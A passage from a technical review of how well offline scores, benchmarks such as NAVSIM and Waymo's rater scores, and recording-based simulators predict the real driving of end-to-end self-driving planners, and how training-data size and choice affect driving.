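The last figure is barely higher than the 0.39 between squared error and completed trips. This is not very surprising, since a reckless car may get most of the way to its destination while hitting things, and a car that soon gets stuck may hit nothing. No offline score could therefore match all three driving scores perfectly, and Codevilla and colleagues recommend reporting several driving scores.

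The disagreement was greater in the real car. Tampuu and colleagues measured the share of time the Lexus spent more than a metre from a human driver's path, and found almost no correlation with the distance per intervention (−0.06). One laser-scanner network drove the whole route without an intervention but was over a metre off the human path 4.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a camera network that needed seven interventions. Average distance from the human path correlated more strongly with distance per intervention (−0.56), but less strongly than offline steering error did (−0.76). At least in this experiment, steering error on recorded driving predicted interventions better than the car's measured position during the drive.

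The number of interventions also varies by chance. One laser-scanner network needed two on its first daytime test and none the next day, then eight and three in two night drives. The count also depends on the safety driver, who has to judge when the car is in danger. Under the Tartu rules, an intervention was not counted if the network happened to turn the wheel in the same direction at the same moment as the safety driver. Some interventions are also a poor measure of steering accuracy. In Aidla's test, five of the six networks turned off towards an excavation site instead of following the main road, a mistake that two human drivers had also made while collecting the data.

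### What a weak correlation is good for

Even an offline score that correlates only weakly with driving quality can save a lot of work by removing the worst models, so that researchers can spend their testing time on the better ones. In PreScan, a single scenario took up to 20 or 30 minutes to simulate, and every test in Estonia needed a car, a safety driver and suitable weather. Tampuu and colleagues suggest using offline scores to discard evident failures before road tests.

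Screening networks by steering error works best when they have the same type of output and the error limit is generous. A limit of 10° would have removed all three of Aidla's path networks, including the one with the fewest interventions. It also helps to keep several candidates for driving tests. At a correlation of 0.39, the network with the lower error is the worse driver in more than a third of pairs, so testing only the network with the lowest error would often miss a better one.

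Ul Haq and colleagues consider offline testing sufficient in one case, when the network only warns the driver and never turns the wheel, because its errors then can't build up.

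## Can recorded data be scored in a way that predicts driving better?

A network that steers needs a stricter test than one that only warns the driver, but researchers still want to do as much of that testing as possible with recordings. Some give more weight to frames in which the network's prediction is uncertain. Others calculate what would happen if a car followed the predicted path, or rebuild the recorded street as a simulation so that the car can take a different path from the human driver.

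### Giving uncertain frames more weight

Aich and colleagues suspected that a network's predictions are often uncertain at the few moments that determine whether a trip succeeds. To measure the uncertainty, they left dropout on after training and ran each frame through the network several times, with different parts switched off each time. The more the outputs vary, the less certain the prediction is.

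The variance of those outputs, uᵢ, sets the weight of the frame in the uncertainty-weighted error (UWE):

UWE = Σₜ βₜ · average over frames of [ uᵢ^γ · ℓₜ(aᵢ, âᵢ) ]

The ℓₜ are ordinary penalties such as the absolute and squared error, βₜ sets how much each of them counts, and γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. Take a hypothetical recording with 95 frames on a straight road and five at a junction, and two networks that both have a variance of 0.1 on the straight and 4 at the junction. With γ = 1 and only the absolute error, they score as follows:

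| Network | Error on the straight | Error at the junction | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0° | 2° | 1.05° | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5° | 10° | 0.98° | 2.05 |

Network B has the lower MAE, but it would probably miss the turn. The weighted score puts A well ahead.

Aich and colleagues tested the idea on 82 versions of TransFuser, a planner that combines camera images with laser scans. The versions drove 36 routes in CARLA, averaging 1.5 kilometres each. The main measure was the Driving Score, which multiplies the share of a route the car completes by a penalty for its infractions, then averages the results over all routes.

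| Offline score | Correlation with Driving Score |
|---|---|
| Quantised error | 0.22 |
| Thresholded relative error | 0.56 |
| Best earlier score | About 0.61 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error, using dropout | 0.69 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error, using an ensemble | 0.80 |

The first two scores, which count mistakes instead of averaging angles, had done better in Codevilla's experiment, at about 0.65. Aich and colleagues blame the simplicity of the earlier test, which used easy towns and ignored infractions. Another likely reason is that a program controlled the speed in Codevilla's test, while these networks had to brake for themselves, and a steering score can't detect a failure to brake.

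The gain over the best earlier score is modest. By the formula used for Codevilla's results, a correlation of 0.61 corresponds to identifying the better driver in 71% of pairs, and 0.69 corresponds to 74%. Using an ensemble, a group of networks whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty, raises the figure to about 80% but takes more computing.

Even these figures may somewhat overstate how well the scores predict driving. Many of the 82 versions are the same network at different stages of training, or with dropout left on while driving to make it worse. This widens the range of quality, which tends to raise correlations. Aich and colleagues also tuned the β weights and don't describe setting any networks aside to check the result.

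The formula can also reward a network for being confidently wrong. If network B were wrong at the junction but had a variance of 0.1 there as well, its weighted error would fall from 2.05 to about 0.10 and it would beat A. Taking the weights from a single reference network and using them for every network under test can prevent this. Aich and colleagues tried this as a sensitivity check and got correlations of 0.67 and 0.73 with two different reference networks. These are about as good as before, which suggests that the weights mainly pick out frames that are hard for any network.

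The team then tested the method on small robot cars. Indoors, on a level floor with constant lighting, a robot had to respond to traffic lights and to mechanical toys that crossed its path. The uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with every measure of driving in this test. Outdoors, a converted radio-controlled car drove a longer route through a pedestrian plaza, with five turns and three people crossing. The weighted error again best predicted whether the car would finish, but the plain average error in steering and throttle better predicted the Driving Score. Aich and colleagues attribute this to the more varied conditions outdoors. They have not yet tried the method on a full-sized car.

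This score suits the older steering datasets because it needs only the recording and the network. The scores below also need a map, labels for other road users or human ratings, and comma.ai's 2016 release has none of these.

### Scoring where a path leads

Displacement error treats the human driver's path as the only right answer. If the driver moved one metre left to pass a parked van, a planner that moves two metres left has the same error as one that goes straight and hits the van. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that instead scores the consequences of the planner's path.

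The planner receives real camera images and the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command at one moment of a recording, and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulated car then follows that path on a map, seen from above, while all other road users move exactly as they did in the recording. The planner gets no new images during those four seconds and can't change its mind. A program then calculates the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDM Score:

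PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car would soon hit something by holding its speed and direction, and 1 otherwise.
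- C (comfort) depends on how sharply the car accelerates and how abruptly that acceleration changes.

A safe, smooth path that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.92. If the same path brings the car too close to the one in front, TTC becomes 0 and the score drops to 0.50. If it leaves the road, the score is 0 regardless of the other terms.

The formula applies to single scenes, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against using it on average subscores. For example, for a car that holds its speed and direction, applying the formula to the published average subscores gives 17.9%, but the average of its scene scores is 20.6%.

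Dauner and colleagues also changed which scenes count. In ordinary driving, that same car would score 79%, against 91% for the human driver, so most scenes can't tell a good planner from a bad one. They removed the scenes in which it scored above 80%, and those in which the human scored below 80%, since these often had annotation errors. On the remaining test scenes, the scores were:

| Planner | PDM Score |
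|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 20.6% |
| Small network with ego status, no camera | 65.6% |
| UniAD | 83.4% |
| TransFuser | 84.0% |
| Human driver | 94.8% |

A network without a camera had matched the leading planners on nuScenes. Here it scores almost 18 points below UniAD, though its 65.6% is still high for a network with no view of the road.

Dauner and colleagues checked the PDM Score against driving in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic. They compared 151 planners, 37 with hand-written rules and 114 learned. For each of the five types of planner, the PDM Score correlated better with the simulator's driving score than a distance-based score did. The correlation was stronger when the simulated drives lasted four seconds instead of 15, presumably because errors had less time to build up.

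This evidence is weaker than it looks because the PDM Score is a reworked version of nuPlan's driving score and shares most of its terms, so some agreement between the two is built in. The planners also received the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the test excluded vision errors. Dauner and colleagues warn that a high PDM Score doesn't always mean a high driving score, and they recommend also testing in simulators such as CARLA.

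### Eight planners on two benchmarks

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, by Yiru Wang and colleagues at Bosch, provides a more independent check. In May 2026 they collected published results for planners with both a PDM Score and a Driving Score from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. For the eight planners with complete results, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, and the PDM Score ordered 25 of the 28 pairs of planners the same way as the Driving Score.

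For displacement error, Wang and colleagues had seven planners. The paper prints the correlation of −0.36 given earlier, but the numbers in its own table give a weaker one:

| Planner | Displacement error | Rank by error (1 = smallest) | Driving Score | Rank by Driving Score (1 = worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 1 | 37.72 | 2 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 2 | 52.80 | 6 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 3 | 39.42 | 3 |
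| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 4 | 65.89 | 7 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 5 | 39.88 | 4 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 6 | 42.91 | 5 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 7 | 23.63 | 1 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 64, so

ρ = 1 − 6 · 64 / (7 · 48) = −0.14

Neither value is close to statistically significant. Even the sign depends on a single planner, TCP, which has by far the largest error and drives the worst. Without TCP, the correlation becomes +0.37, meaning that planners with larger errors tend to drive better.

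#### The case of SafeDrive

The PDM Score's clearest mistake was ranking the planner SafeDrive third, when it came fifth by Driving Score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. They argue that a planner that drives a little too slowly loses almost nothing in four seconds, but over a whole route it misses green lights, collects penalties for slow driving and runs out of time.

It's a plausible story, but their own figures don't support it very well. These are SafeDrive and the two planners that overtook it:

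| Planner | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | PDM Score | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |

SafeDrive made more progress than either of the other two planners. Wang and colleagues explain that the test rules behind these Driving Scores record slow driving separately and relax the time limit, so slowness should have lowered SafeDrive's score only a little. Something else probably went wrong in CARLA, and NAVSIM's subscores don't capture it, because SafeDrive is ahead on all of those shown here. No formula that rewards higher subscores could put these three planners in the right order.

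Chance may also have contributed to SafeDrive's lower Driving Score, which was 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt's and 9 behind VADv2's. The same planner's score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and most published scores come from a single run.

#### How much eight planners can show

By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.55 to 0.98. Eight planners are also too few to show which parts of the formula matter. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 and collisions only 0.45, but all eight planners avoided collisions in at least 97.8% of scenes, so their collision scores barely differed. Multiplying only NC, DAC and EP gave the same correlation as the full score, 0.90.

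The planners differ in their cameras, laser scanners, image networks and planning methods. Newer designs also tend to do better on every test, which would produce a correlation by itself. NAVSIM uses real photographs and CARLA uses computer graphics, so a planner's two scores presumably come from separately trained networks with the same design. The 0.90 correlation is therefore evidence about designs. The evidence is less encouraging for comparing trained versions of one design. When Aich and colleagues calculated the PDM Score for their TransFuser versions in CARLA, it correlated with driving less well than their own score did.

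The PDM Score may also become less informative as researchers train for it. The winner of NAVSIM's first competition in 2024 had learned to predict the subscores of possible paths and choose among them. It scored 91.3%, over 7 points more than the TransFuser baseline. According to a 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues, researchers now often use the PDM Score directly as a reward in further training. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes DrivoR, a planner that reached 94.6% with extra training data, just short of the human's 94.8%. The human loses points almost entirely for progress. DrivoR makes more progress but has more collisions, so its score doesn't mean it drives almost as well as a person.

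### Starting away from the human's line

In NAVSIM, as with displacement error, every test starts where a human driver had put the car, so a planner never has to recover from its own mistakes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage to test this recovery, and it became the basis of NAVSIM's second version.

The first stage works much as before, except that other vehicles now react to the car. It produces a score, s₁, and the position the car reaches after four seconds. For the second stage, the team had already prepared images from positions around the point the human reached, up to two metres to either side and at various distances along the road. The planner gets these images and plans another four seconds from each position. The final score is

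s = s₁ × Σ ŵᵢ · s₂ᵢ

where s₂ᵢ is the score from starting position i. The weight ŵᵢ is larger the closer that position is to where the planner's own first path ended. Suppose a planner scores 0.9 in the first stage. If it scores 1 from a position with a weight of 0.7 but drives off the road from one with a weight of 0.3, its final score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

No camera was at these positions, so the images come from Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a very large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs in three dimensions. A program adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded frames, then renders the street from a new position. This takes one to two hours of computing per scene but is done only once, since every planner can use the same images.

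Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners in nuPlan. The correlation with the simulator's driving score was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage, while average displacement error had almost none. The test also needs only about 13 plans per scene, where the simulator needs 80. The planners again received exact positions instead of images, so the rendering needed a check of its own. For this, the team took a camera planner trained only on real photographs:

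| Images | Starting position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Human driver's | 62.3 |
| Rendered | Human driver's | 61.0 |
| Rendered | Displaced | 44.2 |

Replacing the photographs lowered the planner's score by 1.3 points, and moving it off the path the human drove lowered the score by almost 17 more. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from poor recovery rather than poor images.

The benchmark's public results from March 2026 show the same weakness in much stronger planners. DrivoR's lane-keeping score was 94.8 from the human's position but 56.0 from the displaced ones. Part of that drop may be unavoidable, since a car that starts two metres off line needs time to get back. Still, DrivoR's overall score was 54.5, so this test leaves far more room for improvement than the first version did. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the score predicts how a real car would drive.

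### Asking people to rate the paths

The PDM Score depends on labels for everything the car might hit. *WOD-E2E*, which describes Waymo's dataset of rare situations, gives a flock of birds on the road as an example of something hard to label. A car that briefly leaves the road to avoid a crash also scores 0, even though leaving the road may be the best thing to do. Waymo's researchers therefore asked people to judge the paths.

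Trained raters find the moment when a driver would have to make a decision. Software generates up to 64 possible paths from there and narrows them down to about a dozen. The raters then choose three, at least one of which has to be good. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, the law or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

A planner's own path will rarely match a rated one exactly, so the Rater Feedback Score allows some distance. At normal speeds, the planner's path gets a rated path's full points if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Further away, the points fall quickly:

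points = rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the planner's distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance, measured sideways or lengthways, whichever gives the larger ratio. If, after three seconds, the planner is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 8, it gets 8 × 0.1^0.2 = 5.0 points for that moment. The calculation uses the rated path that gives the most points, averages the results for three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

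That minimum hides differences between bad paths. A planner that turns right when all three rated paths turn left gets a 4, and so does one that closely follows a path the raters gave a 2 for nearly hitting somebody. The minimum also narrows the range of results. Among the planners described in *WOD-E2E*, a small network scored 7.543 and the best, Poutine, scored 7.986. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists 7.84 and 7.856 among the ten best published results in October 2026.

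The ratings measure something other than distance. Across 19 entries, the score had only a mild correlation with average displacement error, and one planner with one of the smallest errors had a lower rating than most. But differing from a poor measure doesn't show that the score is a good one. Waymo's main evidence is that the score rises when a planner gets changes that ought to help, such as more cameras, which raised it from 7.22 to 7.30. Waymo did not compare the ratings with how the planners actually drive. Poutine was also trained with the Rater Feedback Score as its reward, so its lead partly reflects training to maximize that score.

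### Driving inside a recording

Researchers can also use Gaussian splatting to run closed-loop evaluation from recorded driving. The car can keep driving through the rebuilt street because the program can render each new view from wherever the car is.

NVIDIA's AlpaSim is a current example. In the version used for a 2026 competition, planners make ten decisions a second while other road users repeat their recorded movements. A planner gets 0 for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres or more from its route. Otherwise it gets full marks for covering at least 80% of the distance the human did, and proportionally less below that. *Lao Siji* reports results for several planners on 433 such scenes, on two other simulators built from recordings (HUGSIM and Odyssey), and on NAVSIM's first set of test scenes:

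| Planner | Trained in AlpaSim | PDM Score | Extended PDM Score | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot | No | 82.0 | 80.5 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |
| AutoVLA | No | 89.5 | 89.2 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| DrivoR | No | 93.7 | 90.1 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 91.7 | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| py123d_garage | Yes | 88.6 | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
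| Lao Siji | Yes | 88.5 | 88.7 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |

DrivoR has the highest PDM Score but failed 217 of the 433 AlpaSim scenes. The two planners that were trained in AlpaSim had lower PDM Scores but did far better there. The paper gives no rank correlation because that training makes the comparison unfair.

The results are better for the four other planners. The extended PDM Score, which adds terms such as lane keeping, ranks them in the same order as HUGSIM and Odyssey do. It agrees less well with AlpaSim, where openpilot ranks first. Four planners are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense. A score that always starts from the human's position can rank planners that learned only from recordings, but it misses most of what a planner gains by practising recovery. The failures are consistent with this explanation. Among planners without such practice, leaving the road or the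 route caused 2.5 to 3.8 times as many zero scores as front collisions did. For the two with practice, the numbers were about equal.

These simulators have faults of their own. Álvarez Guinarte (2026), in *Training end-to-end planners in sensor-level simulation*, built one from recorded drives and found failures that offline tests had not revealed. But the images got worse as the car moved sideways from the recorded path, so they are least reliable when the car is drifting. Vehicles that repeat their recorded movements also cause problems. In AlpaSim, one can hit a car from behind if that car stops correctly at a junction but sets off later than the human driver did.

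A planner's score also depends on the software between the planner and the simulated wheels. An early version of Lao Siji, trained only on recordings, scored 0.466 when the simulator followed its paths directly. With an extra layer of rules for speed and for following other cars, the same network scored 0.766. When two planners score differently, part of the gap may therefore come from this software.

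There is little direct evidence of how well good results in such a simulator carry over to real roads. *Dash2Sim* (2026) rebuilt 4,244 scenes from 4,375 dashcam videos of roadworks. All the human drivers had got through without incident, so the team checked whether their drives scored well when replayed in the simulation. This check can expose errors in the rebuilt scene or the map, but it doesn't test the images, because planners in that simulator receive positions instead.

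*Cam2Sim* (2026) describes a more direct comparison. A research car with automated driving software drove down a 450-metre residential street in Munich with three bends, parked cars and a 30 km/h limit. The team then rebuilt the street in CARLA and compared the real drive with two simulated versions, one with CARLA's own graphics and one with images rendered from the recording. The paper calls this a preliminary validation. A test on one street can show whether one car behaves similarly in simulation and on the road, but testing whether the simulator ranks planners correctly would require driving many planners in both.

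## How much difference does the size of the dataset make?

Recording more driving is a simpler remedy for a small dataset than developing a better score or simulator. Training on more hours may make a model drive better, though the evidence is mixed. Testing on more hours may make the results more reliable, but only up to a limit, however much driving is recorded.

### From 12 minutes to 25 hours

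In one of their CARLA comparisons, Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network on four amounts of driving and kept everything else fixed.

| Training data | Squared error, familiar town | Trips completed | Squared error, new town | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 hours | 0.0086 | 11 of 25 | 0.0481 | 0 of 25 |
| 1 hour | 0.0025 | 11 of 25 | 0.0217 | 1 of 25 |
| 5 hours | 0.0005 | 15 of 25 | 0.0093 | 2 of 25 |
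| 25 hours | 0.0007 | 19 of 25 | 0.0166 | 1 of 25 |

In the familiar town, more training data helped. If the amount made no difference, a gap as wide as 11 completed trips against 19 would occur only about 4% of the time. But squared error did not track these gains well. Going from 12 minutes of data to an hour cut the error by 71% without adding a single completed trip. Going from 5 hours to 25 raised the error from 0.0005 to 0.0007, while the success rate rose from 60% to 76%. Those four extra trips could be luck, but choosing by squared error would have meant rejecting the network that drove best. Thresholded relative error is lower for the better network here, but only slightly, with 92.6% of frames outside its limit against 92.8%.

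In the new town, the network never completed more than 2 of its 25 trips, even though the largest dataset had 125 times as much driving as the smallest. All the training footage came from one town in four kinds of weather, so extra hours mostly meant more drives down the same streets. Simple changes to the training images or the error penalty helped far more. The 25-hour network has the same figures as the high-dropout one in the earlier table on regularisation, where altering the training images raised completed trips in the new town from 1 to 9. In another comparison, replacing the squared-error penalty with an absolute-error penalty raised them from 5 to 13.

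### Half a million frames from one car

comma.ai's 2016 release has about 522,000 frames, which sounds like a lot of examples. But they come from 11 recordings of one car with one camera, and frames from the same drive share the weather, the traffic and often the road. Statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent examples such a sample is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per drive, and ρ is the share of the variation in a model's error that comes from differences between drives. If ρ is 0.1 and the 11 recordings are equally long, with about 47,500 frames each, then n_eff is about 110. The average error on all 522,000 frames is then about as uncertain as an average over 110 unrelated frames. If ρ is 0.01, n_eff is about 1,100. Both values of ρ are guesses, but with this many frames n_eff is close to 11/ρ, so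 only more drives would raise it noticeably. Filming at 40 frames a second instead of 20 would double the number of frames but leave n_eff almost unchanged.

The formula describes the precision of an average, and there is no equally simple one for how much a network can learn. But the problem is similar, because comma.ai's dataset contains only one example of anything that varies from car to car, such as camera height or steering response.

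Even very large datasets contain overlapping examples. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained models on 447,000 hours of human driving, cut into 541 million examples. Each example covers 16 seconds and starts 1.5 seconds after the previous one, so neighbours share 91% of their content. Together, the examples last more than five times as long as the original driving. The team lists this overlap as one likely reason its models' improvement slowed. Still, the driving came from nearly 6 million separate trips. Waymo had about 60,000 times as many hours as comma.ai released, and about 500,000 times as many drives.

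Rare events are the hardest to collect. Waymo built its dataset of unusual situations from events that take up less than 0.03% of daily driving. At that rate, a 7.25-hour dataset would contain less than eight seconds of them.

### What the scaling studies found

Scaling studies measure how a model improves as its training data grows. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, and *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from NVIDIA. Both studies trained planners that turn sensor data into a path, whereas Waymo's models receive the map and the positions of other road users.

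| Study | Training data | Fitted offline error | Driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 10,000 to 4 million clips (about 30,000 hours) | 0.683 · x^−0.188 | Improved, but not by a power law |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | 0.543 + 1.358 · x^−0.396 | No improvement after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Up to 447,000 hours | L∞ + a · C^b, with b negative | Failures kept falling |

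In the first two formulas, x is the amount of training data. In Waymo's, C is the amount of training compute, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The first two formulas use different scales, so only their shapes are comparable. Under Zheng's law, doubling the data always cuts the error by 12%, so halving the error takes 40 times as much data. Naumann's law has a floor of 0.543, however much data is used.

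#### A kilometre between failures

Naumann and colleagues made their offline test hard by taking the training and test drives from separate regions and by withholding the car's past path, so the network couldn't simply extend that path. The network did receive the car's current speed and acceleration. The error, measured as the distance between the predicted and recorded positions after three seconds, fell with every increase in data, to 0.912 metres at 8,192 hours.

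By then the error was about 0.58 on the formula's scale, and unlimited driving of the same kind could reduce it by only about 7% more. The team estimated that a 1% improvement would take some 4,000 additional hours, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the curve the team fitted to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for an accuracy that took 8,192.

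A larger network matched the smaller network's best error with only about 3,000 hours of driving, so part of the smaller network's remaining error came from its size rather than from a shortage of data.

The driving results are much worse. In NVIDIA's simulator, the team measured how far the car got on two quiet highways before it left the drivable area. This distance increased until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre, which means a failure about every 36 seconds at 100 km/h. The fitted offline error still fell by another 16% between 256 and 8,192 hours.

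Two highways are a narrow test, and networks that learned from real photographs may have struggled with simulated images. The team altered the training images to reduce that difference and also tried a larger planning component, but neither helped. They attribute the problem partly to distribution shift and suggest adding examples of recovery from mistakes, which extra hours of ordinary driving rarely contain.

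Zheng and colleagues had a less discouraging result when they tested their planners in 100 scenes rebuilt from recordings. Their score combined safety, comfort, traffic rules, efficiency and navigation. Efficiency and navigation improved steadily with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. Compliance with traffic rules rose unevenly. The offline test used 1,300 other scenes, and the team warns that the two test settings were not aligned, so the offline curves may differ in shape from these partly because the scenes were different.

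#### Waymo's case for offline loss

The best evidence that an offline score can track how well a model drives comes from Waymo. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of one design, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights. Each model predicts the movements of eight road users at once, and its loss is higher when it assigned a lower probability to their actual movements. The team then briefly retrained a series of these models to plan one car's path along a given route, and tested them in simulated driving.

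Each simulated scene lasted 30 seconds, with ten decisions a second. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, and learned models controlled the rest. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. As training compute increased, the offline loss and the number of failures both fell, following curves of the same form. The team concludes that offline performance "can serve as a good proxy for closed loop".

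That conclusion has limits. Two of the three kinds of failure are departures from what the human driver did, and the loss measures such departures too, so some agreement between loss and failures is built in. The models received positions instead of images, so poor vision could not cause a failure. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because model size and computing grew along with it. The team estimates that the best way to use ten times as much computing is to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on 2.8 times as many examples. They also state that their range of computing is too narrow to establish that driving failures follow a power law.

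Baniodeh and colleagues say their results differ from those of earlier studies because those studies compared models of different designs, sizes and training objectives. This can't be the whole explanation, since NVIDIA also kept its design fixed and its cars still stopped improving. One difference is that Waymo's models choose each movement from a fixed list, which the team suspects may reduce compounding errors. Another is that the planner samples 128 possible futures at every step and picks a typical one that makes good progress, so a single odd prediction does little harm.

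According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, the link Waymo found does not hold across different designs. Waymo tested only one design, so the evidence for this claim has to come from other comparisons, such as the comparison of seven planners in the previous section.

A fairly small design change can improve a planner's driving while barely changing its offline error. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) compressed their planner's internal map of the surroundings from 10,000 cells to 375. The share of routes it completed successfully in CARLA rose from 36.4% to 57.4%, but its average offline path error fell only from 1.45 to 1.43 metres, which would have given a researcher no reason to prefer either version. The team suspects that the uncompressed version had memorised landmarks that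 happened to go with certain actions.

#### Why the gains run out

Holtz and colleagues also doubled their training data several times and measured the driving directly. They compared a planner that outputs a single path, as NVIDIA's does, with one that uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it into one of several plausible paths. Both completed more routes with each doubling, but the single-path planner's gains slowed after about 8,000 scenes, while the diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset.

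The likely reason is that drivers respond differently to the same situation. If half of them pass a stopped van on the left and half wait behind it, the path with the lowest average squared error is somewhere in between, and may clip the van. More recordings only make the estimate of that path more precise. A diffusion planner can choose either to pass or to wait.

This doesn't explain NVIDIA's result very well, because there is little to disagree about on a quiet highway. A better candidate explanation is that Holtz and colleagues trained their planners on randomly shifted camera views to teach them to recover from compounding errors. Their expert driver was also a rule-based program, which is easier to copy than thousands of people with different habits.

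In a simulation without images, the gains levelled off sooner. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained a behaviour-cloning model on recorded nine-second scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset. With more scenes, collisions and departures from the road fell and progress rose, but the improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, or only 50 hours of driving. They also trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises in the simulator and is rewarded for good driving. That model overtook the cloned one on progress after 1,000 scenes, or two and a half hours of recordings, and had far fewer collisions.

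Jeon and colleagues examined the models' internal signals and found that training on more data helped the models ignore distant vehicles, but they still identified the dangerous vehicle too late in near-collisions. When the team removed other vehicles at random, which should make driving easier, the models drove worse.

### Which hours to add

Ordinary driving is mostly uneventful. Lane keeping makes up 91.8% of NVIDIA's dataset, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. At those proportions, an extra thousand hours would add 918 hours of lane keeping and 82 hours of turns and lane changes.

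Zheng and colleagues sorted their clips into 23 types of situation and chose two that their planner handled badly. They then added more clips of those two types while keeping the training set at 2 million clips.

| Situation | Clips of this type | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes on the way to a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road or highway from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
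| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

Adding about 1,900 clips of cars joining a main road cut the error in that situation by a quarter. Adding about 17,000 clips of the lane changes, less than 1% of the training set, cut the error there by a third. Under the team's scaling law, cutting the overall error by that much would take about eight times as much data of every kind. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of adding selected clips, because the team picked situations with plenty of room for improvement. It also covers only offline error.

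A large enough dataset can make up for some missing variety, because it can include the parts of a situation even when it has no examples of the whole. The same team left two types of situation out of training. With 50,000 training clips, the planner's error on these situations was clearly larger than on similar types it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap narrowed, and it disappeared for one of the two, steering around an obstacle on a highway. The training data included fast driving and slow manoeuvres around obstacles separately, and the planner could evidently combine them.

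Even a very large set of ordinary trips will contain few of the situations that human drivers avoid. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a planner whose developers added simulated examples of unfamiliar situations to its training data. On the second version of NAVSIM, the planner's score fell by 1.8 points when it started from the human driver's position and rose by 8.3 points when it started from displaced positions. A test that used only the human driver's position would have made the added data look harmful.

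*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls for a shift in focus from the quantity of data to its value, which is roughly the view the field has reached. A fleet of customers' cars, like the one comma.ai later used, helps with both quantity and value because each car adds data from its own roads, weather and driver.

### Seven hours without a failure

A longer test recording gives a more precise average error and includes more rare situations, but finding out how often a model fails when it steers requires letting it drive.

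Suppose a steering model drove a real car for 7.25 hours, the length of comma.ai's dataset, without a failure. If failures happen independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). The highest rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / 7.25 ≈ 0.41 failures per hour

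Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is about three divided by the amount of testing. A car that drove for seven and a quarter hours without a failure could therefore still fail about once every two hours and 25 minutes.

A human steered for all 7.25 hours of comma.ai's recording, so a model scored on it has driven for zero hours, and the rule of three gives no upper limit on its failure rate. The same is true of Waymo's 447,000 hours, which came entirely from human drivers.

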